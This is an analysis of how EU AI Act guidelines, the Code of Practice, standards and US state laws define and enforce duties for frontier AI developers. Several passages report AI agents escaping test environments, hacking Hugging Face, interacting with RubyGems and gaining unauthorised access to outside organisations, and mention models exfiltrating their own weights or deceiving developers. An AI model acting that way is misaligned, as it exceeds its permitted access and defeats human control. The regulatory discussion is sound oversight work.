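The annex to the guidelines assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and 50% utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 of the chips pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks. The other method, for large language models of a common design, multiplies the number of parameters (P) by the number of training tokens (D) and by six:

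C ≈ 6 × P × D

As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training data that another model generated). A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. If it builds on existing model weights, it also has to count the compute used to train them.

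The Commission lets providers leave out safety testing, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that score outputs, and the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. They can also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

Suppose the parent model took 6×10²⁵ FLOP to train. Generating private training data with it takes 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and training the smaller model on that data takes another 4×10²⁴. The smaller model's total is 7×10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. If the developer had to count the parent's training, the total would be 6.7×10²⁵, well over the threshold. If the developer published the generated data, it could apparently also leave out the compute used to generate it and report 4×10²⁴.

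The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the parent's training, which plainly contributed to the smaller model's capabilities. The exception is reasonable in that, without it, a tiny model that runs on a phone could be presumed to pose systemic risk because of how its parent was trained. But a good distilled model can come close to its parent on many tasks, and under the exception the Commission would have to designate such a model individually.

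The exception may help a company less when it distils its own model. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. On that reading, the company could have the same duties for the smaller model as for the original, regardless of the compute used to make it, though the guidelines don't settle this.

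Estimates also need only be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8×10²⁴ FLOP may really have used 1.04×10²⁵, just above the threshold, and the same is possible for any reported figure from about 7.7×10²⁴ up to the threshold. Providers may not deliberately underreport, because they have to use their best judgement and document their assumptions. But a company whose estimate falls below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, so it keeps its calculations to itself unless the AI Office asks for them. The margin matters only for models near the threshold, and the largest developers are far above it.

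The Commission could move models across the statutory threshold by editing this annex. Counting the parent model in distillation would tighten the Act. Leaving out all synthetic data would loosen it, but would be hard to reconcile with a recital that names synthetic data generation as part of training.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The one-third test for companies that modify another company's model is only an indication of whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

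| Original training compute | Modifier spends | Line | Provider, by the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 6×10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ | No |
| Known: 6×10²⁵ FLOP | 5×10²⁴ | 2×10²⁵ | No |
| Unknown, systemic-risk model | 5×10²⁴ | About 3.3×10²⁴ | Yes |
| Unknown, other model | 5×10²² | About 3.3×10²² | Yes |

The modifier in the first row has no provider duties, even though it used more compute than the Act's threshold for presuming that a new model poses systemic risk. A company that used the same amount to train a model from scratch would have all the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

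In the second and third rows, the same work has opposite results depending on what the modifier knows about the original model's training compute. The modifier can easily avoid the worse result by estimating that the original used more than 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule is less unfair than it looks. It also makes sense for safety, because a modifier who can't say how large the model was probably shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

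The Commission defends the relative test by pointing out that training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes proportionally more compute, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. It admits that few modifications currently meet its threshold and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

The one-third threshold is weak because compute is a poor measure of danger here. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of that amount. The underlying test mentions a significant change in systemic risk, so the European Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider. But in its FAQ, the Commission presents one-third of the original compute as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and assures developers that most fine-tuning will fall outside the rules. A company that relied on this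 and then faced an investigation would have a fair complaint.

A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data it used. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks.

Companies can also become providers without modifying a model. Suppose an American developer offers a model only outside the EU, and a European start-up builds a product on it. The Commission treats the American company as the provider once the product reaches the EU market, unless that company has clearly excluded use of the model there, in which case the start-up becomes the provider. If the model poses systemic risk, the start-up would have to assess and secure a model it didn't train and perhaps can't inspect, which would probably stop it from launching the product.

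The guidelines are strict about open-source models as well. The Act exempts providers of freely licensed models from the documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's reading, a developer loses the exemption if it limits the licence to research, requires a separate licence from companies with many monthly users, or offers the model only on a platform that shows paid advertisements. A developer may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the ban is proportionate. On this point the guidelines are more permissive than the usual definition of open source, under which a licence cannot rule out fields of use.

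### Four readings that matter for safety

Four of the Commission's interpretations of the Act affect how developers handle dangerous capabilities. The Commission could revise each one by publishing new guidelines.

| Words in the Act | Commission's reading | A looser revision | A stricter revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against systemic risk "along the entire model's lifecycle" | The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run | Begin it when the provider prepares a release | Begin it at planning, or require a new assessment for every major version |
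| "Placing on the market": the first supply of a model for distribution or use in a commercial activity | Some internal use counts | Count only uses in which outsiders deal with the model | Count the use of a model to develop its successor |
| A model may escape the class "due to its specific characteristics" | Safeguards are not a reason to escape it | Accept safeguards that have passed outside tests | Also refuse arguments based on forecast capabilities |
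| Providers must report "serious incidents" | Theft of a model's weights counts, as does a model copying them out itself | Count only the harms in the Act's definition | Add failed attempts and escapes that did no damage |

The guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, when the model acquires its general abilities. A developer therefore has to assess risks while it is still building the model, before any customer can use it. If it began assessing them only at release, it would discover a dangerous ability only after running the model internally for months.

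The Act supports this reading fairly well. It requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* meet the threshold, and according to a recital, companies can know this before training ends because they allocate the compute in advance. So at least one duty begins during development. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

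Reading "lifecycle" broadly can also help developers. Everything a provider later builds from one pre-training run counts as the same model. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission extends that deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Taken literally, this wording can give the later deadline to a much-improved version released in late 2026 if the first version from the same pre-training run was on the market in July 2025. A revision could close this gap by limiting the extension to versions already on the market.

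The guidelines' reading on internal use covers a model that a company uses for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. This reading is mostly the converse of a recital that frees companies from the model duties for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect anyone's rights. It still sounds like a stretch, because "supply" normally requires a recipient. The same recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

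How much this covers depends on what "essential" means. An unreleased model that answers a company's customer emails probably qualifies. Lawyers could argue either way about a model that the company's engineers use to write code for a product on sale. A model that a lab uses only to design its next model probably falls outside, although many people worried about loss of control consider this one of the riskiest uses. The Commission could include such models by adding one example to the guidelines, and the recital would give it some support for doing so.

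The Commission reasons that a model with mitigations still poses the underlying risk, and that the provider has to keep assessing it. The mitigations then count towards fulfilling the provider's duties. Letting safeguards take a model out of the class would be a bad rule, because users find ways round refusals and a thief with the weights can train them away. Worse, a developer whose safeguards were good enough to qualify would no longer have a duty to keep checking that they worked. That reading isn't absurd, though, since a developer could call the refusals it trained into a model one of the model's "specific characteristics".

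The Commission's reading of what counts as an incident departs furthest from the Act's definition, which was written for AI systems and covers events such as deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that copies its weights to an outside server has not yet caused any of these harms. The Commission includes such cases, along with other serious cybersecurity breaches, because they bear on the provider's duties to reduce risks and secure the model. That is sensible, because a report is of little use once a stolen or escaped model has killed someone. A company that had failed to report such a breach could argue before the EU courts that a breach is not one of the harms the definition lists.

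### From dialogue to formal requests

In the first year, before the Commission could enforce these duties, the AI Office invited providers to contact it about difficulties and encouraged informal cooperation during training. Companies preparing their first systemic-risk model could expect "particular consideration". Providers of older models did not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn data, where that was impossible or disproportionately costly. The Commission was firmer about notification, giving companies already training a systemic-risk model for later release two weeks from 2 August 2025 to notify it.

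Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safety measures and order a recall. In a later FAQ, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office said it had relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies, expected these to intensify after August, and would use formal powers when dialogue fell short. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 staff evaluated models.

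The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI models its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It called them simple requests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and had found the first year very cooperative, argues that they were less simple than that. The letters show that the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the general-purpose and systemic-risk criteria, written the documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

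Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the questions covered how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said such requests are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

By then the Commission was under pressure to do more, because AI agents had been breaking out of tests. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

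One of those incidents tested the guidelines' interpretation of "serious incident". In May, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required. This happened during the year without fines, but the Commission announced in the guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce against any provider not fully compliant on that date. That could include a provider whose report was still missing.

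### Can the Act reach a model in testing?

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the AI Act's scientific advisers on 9 October that in its first requests the Office had asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

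Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

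That answer is hard to reconcile with the guidelines. In September the Commission had told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which includes testing. The two statements are consistent only if the duty exists during testing and the Commission chooses not to enforce it until something escapes. A duty to prevent escapes is much less effective if the regulator acts only after one. The promise is also weaker than guidance because it was an anonymous remark to a journalist, which no company could confidently rely on in court.

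The official's trigger, an effect on the EU market, is not in the guidelines either. They tie the duties to supplying a model, and hacking a company is not supplying it with one. The Act itself exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent's accidental escape onto the internet doesn't fit that exception well, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

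The Commission's argument is stronger when the company later puts the model on sale. The model then has a provider and, under the guidelines, a single lifecycle that began at pre-training, so the AI Office can ask how the company controlled the risks at every stage. If the model never reaches the market, Scannell's reading is stronger, unless the company's internal use of it counts as placing it on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on the question, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product is placed on the market or put into service.

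Even if the Commission wins this argument, its remedies suit products better than experiments. It can withdraw a model from the market, but that achieves little if the model isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin notes that companies can respond to an order by announcing that they have shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. The Commission could clarify this in its next guidelines, which would help developers more than a statement about recalls.

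It does not appear to have fined any model provider so far.

### The review of the 10²⁵ threshold

The Commission has also considered changing the compute threshold in the Act. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). An act on enforcement procedures and fines for general-purpose models topped the list. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, among other items. No delegated act changing the threshold seems to have followed.

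The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, including advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but these two advances can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes 10²⁵ FLOP affordable for more companies, most of them well behind the leaders. If the class is meant only for the most advanced models, that is a reason to raise the threshold.

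Raising the threshold would release models just above the current one from all the extra duties at once. Lowering it would bring in smaller developers, including some that distil larger models. Parliament or the Council could block either change, but the Commission can revise its rules for counting compute without their approval.

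## What happens when codes and technical standards fill in the law?

The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how a developer can tell whether it has the extra duties for models with systemic risk, but not how to carry them out. Article 55 of the AI Act gives little detail either. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up, and may later come from technical standards. If the standards never arrive or are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" through a binding implementing act.

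### From one sentence to ten commitments

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter describe it as "a way of complying" with the Act's duties on systemic risk, so a company may comply in another way.

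The chapter breaks those duties into ten commitments. A provider first describes its general approach in a framework. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests the model and compares the results with capability levels it defined in advance. For biological weapons, it might set one level at helping a novice follow a published procedure and a higher one at helping an expert design a new pathogen. It has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, add safeguards if it isn't, and report on the model to the AI Office.

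The commitments replace "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a signatory's first report of an incident: two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The code is much looser on how much risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office. That was probably unavoidable in 2025, when experts had no agreed measures for most of these risks, but it means two signatories can honour the same commitment and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

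### What each document is worth in law

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard | Common specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts, for the Commission | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission |
| Legal effect | Helps a provider show that it complies | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |
| For models with systemic risk | In use since August 2025 | The Commission had requested none by October 2026 | None |

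The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains. For example, if the Commission doubted that a company had tested its model properly for hacking skills, but the company had followed a harmonised standard on such tests, the Commission would have to prove that the company had still broken the law. Following the code would give the company good evidence in its favour but would not shift the burden of proof.

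Parliament and the Council spelled out this difference when they amended the Act in 2026. A recital in the amendment describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity (Council of the EU, 2026). For that reason, the amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Such approval would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU (PPC Land, 2025). Providers can now rely on a code once the AI Office and the AI Board have assessed it as adequate. Member states still have a voice through the Board, but they no longer have a formal procedure for approving the text that most frontier developers follow.

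For those developers, the advantages of a standard are still theoretical. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the Commission had not yet asked for standards for general-purpose models and was referring companies to the code instead.

### The price of not signing

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer was among them.

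Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainties and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

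A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it has to explain more about how it meets them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the code sets much the same terms for non-signatories as the Commission later set for the code on AI-generated content, including more requests for information and a "gap analysis" against the code. A developer that doesn't sign may also get more requests for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what the developer does.

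The AI Office's reason is fair, since it knows less about a company that has promised nothing specific. But the gap analysis still compares companies against the code even if they rejected it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, because Meta refused to sign and the Commission does not appear to have fined it. Signing doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since OpenAI signed and still filed no report on the RubyGems incident.

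Companies also have more influence over the code than over the Commission's guidelines. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but it has to invite signatories to sign each new version, and they can withdraw at any time. Some may leave if a revision is too strict, but a looser one carries no such risk, so the arrangement slightly favours loosening the code.

### Which risks a developer must assess

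The code's drafters both loosened and tightened the duty before anyone signed the code, most clearly in the list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept discrimination on the list. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) cut the compulsory list to four by moving discrimination to a second list of risks for companies to consider and treating automated AI research as part of loss of control.

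The final code keeps the four compulsory risks. It also requires each company to decide for itself whether its model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. That restores some of what the third draft removed, but if a company concludes that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, the code does not require it to assess that discrimination any further.

Both sides of this dispute can cite the Act. It defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate as much as a new one. But a recital on systemic risks mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The drafters' reading fits the definition better, and the Act's rules on high-risk systems cover discrimination in hiring or lending. However, those rules did not yet apply when the drafters made the change, and they still don't.

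The drafters tightened the requirement for outside testing. The first draft called for sufficient independent testing before release but left "sufficient" largely undefined. Under the final text, qualified outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless the company can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or has searched early for evaluators and found none. A company that finds none must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Article 55 requires testing but mentions outside testing nowhere; only a recital does, with the qualifier "as appropriate". This gives some support to Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the scope of the Act.

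### Interpreting the interpretation

Article 55 also leaves open who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. Commitment 8 of the code fills that gap, and on 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret that commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

The commitment has three measures. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee risk, while the executives who run research own the risks their work creates. A chief risk officer who isn't responsible for shipping products might support and monitor those executives, and internal auditors might check that the arrangement works. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give these people enough staff, money, information and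 computing power. Measure 8.3 is about promoting a healthy risk culture.

The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure as EU lawyers interpret legislation, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It also considers two general principles of EU law: proportionality, which favours demanding no more of a company than the aim requires, and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that gives a provision practical effect. These principles can conflict. A small developer could argue from proportionality that one person may hold two of the four roles, but letting the head of research monitor the risks of research would defeat the purpose of separating the roles.

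The report then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends priorities for each measure, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A non-binding commitment, measure and checklist now turn the Act's duty to mitigate risk into items a compliance officer can tick off.

American bank examiners turned a similar text, their 2011 letter on models, into a requirement. The letter also covered who should check whose work, and banks treated it as law. The AI Office has no examiners stationed inside OpenAI or Google, and a report ranks below even the Commission's guidelines, so the office could ignore the checklist. But it has few evaluators, which gives it good reason to use a ready-made list of questions. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently, and the checklist could easily become the taskforce's shared interpretation of the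 code.

### How late standards moved the law

Companies making high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, have no equivalent of this code. They were supposed to have harmonised standards instead. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write them. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

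In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission rejected the quicker option of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, because the standard's concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been both adopted and cited in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the internal procedures of organisations that provide AI systems. A company that follows it gets the presumption of conformity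 for its management system, but not for the accuracy of the recruitment software it sells.

By then Parliament and the Council had changed the timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment of 8 July, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and slow national preparations. It moved the high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties were due to start.

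The Act did not make those duties conditional on standards. A provider could show compliance by other means, and the Commission had the power to write common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it was not planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The delay was therefore a political choice. It was defensible because, without standards, thousands of companies would have had to guess what counts as adequate human oversight, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged their guesses differently. But the people the duties protect, such as rejected job applicants, will wait 16 months longer for that protection because private committees were late with the standards.

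Some high-risk systems could remain permanently exempt from the new requirements. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the new date, it can generally keep selling that type without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The postponement gives companies more time to launch such systems.

### Who writes the standards

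JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and the national members vote on the finished text. Seven Commission officials attend as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees the Act's implementation.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it has no official data on the members' employers. It cited a March 2025 survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

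That survey is weak evidence against the complaint. "Independents" may include consultants, and the Observatory had demanded, among other things, that consultants disclose their clients. Headcounts are also a poor measure of who has the time to write the text. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting, and the one for small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286. However, the trade unions' organisation gets an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not only those on AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process.

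The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't justify keeping members' employers secret.

The membership matters because these standards involve more than engineering. The European Ombudsman points out in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the drafters also have to make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights. For example, they have to decide how large a difference in error rates between ethnic groups is tolerable. The Commission's checklist for assessing standards tells drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements, but it is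 hard to see how they could write a usable standard on bias without doing so.

### Who can read them

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that had swelled and cracked the floors of a youth centre. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail.

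In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which earn money by selling their texts. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

On that reasoning, anyone should be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission now that the Official Journal has cited it. Before then, access was much more limited. Outsiders could comment during a public enquiry, and the German standards body DIN (2026) offered the draft for sale from €149.80. The committee keeps its minutes and working papers internal, and its code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what or whom they work for.

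The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. In April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that the Court had not decided this question. The Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with a meaningful review of finished standards but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

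The code of practice was drafted more openly than standards are, although it has less legal effect. Its drafters published three drafts that anyone could read for free, so outsiders could notice when discrimination was removed from the compulsory list of risks. If standards eventually replace the code for the most capable models, companies that follow them will gain a presumption of conformity, but the public will no longer see most of the drafting. Parliament and member states would gain a formal right to object to a published standard, which they lack for guidelines, but the Commission would decide whether to keep the standard.

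### Pass marks in China

China's standards for generative AI services set numerical pass marks. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer such services to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the requirements for that assessment. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 random samples of training data and find at least 96% acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Unacceptable content includes political speech that conflicts with "core socialist values". A national standard covering the same subjects, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is officially only recommended, but a company that ignores it risks being unable to register, much as American drug companies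 follow FDA guidance because they need approval. The European code contains no comparable pass marks, and developers of general-purpose models need no approval before release in the EU.

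## How could guidance change frontier AI safety duties in the United States?

On paper, American developers don't need approval to release a model. Their binding safety duties come mainly from laws in California, New York and Illinois, which have nearly identical definitions. The federal government relies on export controls and an unpublished "voluntary framework." All three states allow a federal guidance document to substitute for some of their own requirements, so a federal agency could change what state law requires, at least temporarily, by editing its guidance.

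### Three laws with nearly the same definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has applied since January 2026. Davis Polk notes that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026.

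All three laws apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On the European Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, a training run on 10,000 chips would pass the EU threshold in a little over three weeks and the American one in nearly eight months.

Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Illinois does not require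 the framework until 2028, when it also starts to require an annual independent audit.

Each developer writes its own framework, so developers do much of the interpreting themselves. They can also loosen a framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Only a state attorney general can sue over breaches of the main duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. If an attorney general interprets a term leniently, members of the public can't ask a court to apply a stricter interpretation to a developer.

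### Who can interpret the open terms

New York's legislature gave officials the most room to interpret its act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) can make rules on any part of the act, and New York's procedural law, like the federal one, exempts explanatory statements from rulemaking requirements.

SB 53 gave no such general power to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. State law also generally bars California agencies from enforcing a guideline or bulletin of general application that they haven't adopted as a regulation. The attorney general can publish legal advisories, such as those issued in January 2025 on how existing state law applies to AI, but they don't bind courts.

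| Open term | Who can interpret it, and how | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: a "foreseeable and material" risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Developers in their frameworks; attorneys general in advisories and lawsuits; New York's office by rule or letter | Only risks that the developer's own tests have revealed | Also risks that outsiders have found in similar models |
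| Exception for information "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" | The same | Covers an answer if each fact in it is online somewhere | Doesn't cover an answer that assembles scattered facts into a working plan |
| Critical safety incident: a model deceives its developer outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | The same | Any test counts as such an evaluation | Only a test built to provoke deception counts |
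| 10²⁶ operations | Legislatures set the number; attorneys general and New York's office can explain how to count | Leave out synthetic data and the parent model in distillation | Count both |
| $500 million in revenue, including affiliates | Legislatures set the number; New York's office can explain it to companies that register | An affiliate needs majority ownership | An investor with decisive influence is also an affiliate |
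| Independent audit (Illinois) | Auditors in their own standards; the attorney general in lawsuits | Check that the developer wrote a framework and followed it | Also test whether the safeguards work |
| "Substantially equivalent" federal document | California and New York by regulation; Illinois on a website | Compare the overall purpose | Compare each deadline and definition |

The exception for public information may matter most for biological weapons. Nearly every fact in a dangerous protocol has probably been published somewhere, so if the exception applies whenever the individual facts are public, a developer could disregard much of the help its model gives. The stricter reading, which requires that a similar plan already be public, fits the law better, because a list of scattered facts is not "substantially similar" to a plan that combines them.

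Guidance can't fill some gaps because the statutes are too clear. In all three states, theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The European Commission could interpret a vaguer provision to cover thefts and models that copy themselves out of a developer's systems, but an American office can't do that in an FAQ. If foreign spies stole a developer's best model, the developer would normally have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. New York's office could close the gap with a binding rule, because the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

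The state laws don't mention synthetic data or distillation. They do count the computing power used for any "material modifications" that a developer makes to an earlier model. A strict official could argue that distilling a large model into a small one is a modification, though most engineers would call the small model a new one. In California and New York, a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has no duties unless it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power itself to meet the threshold, so these states need no counterpart to the EU's one-third test.

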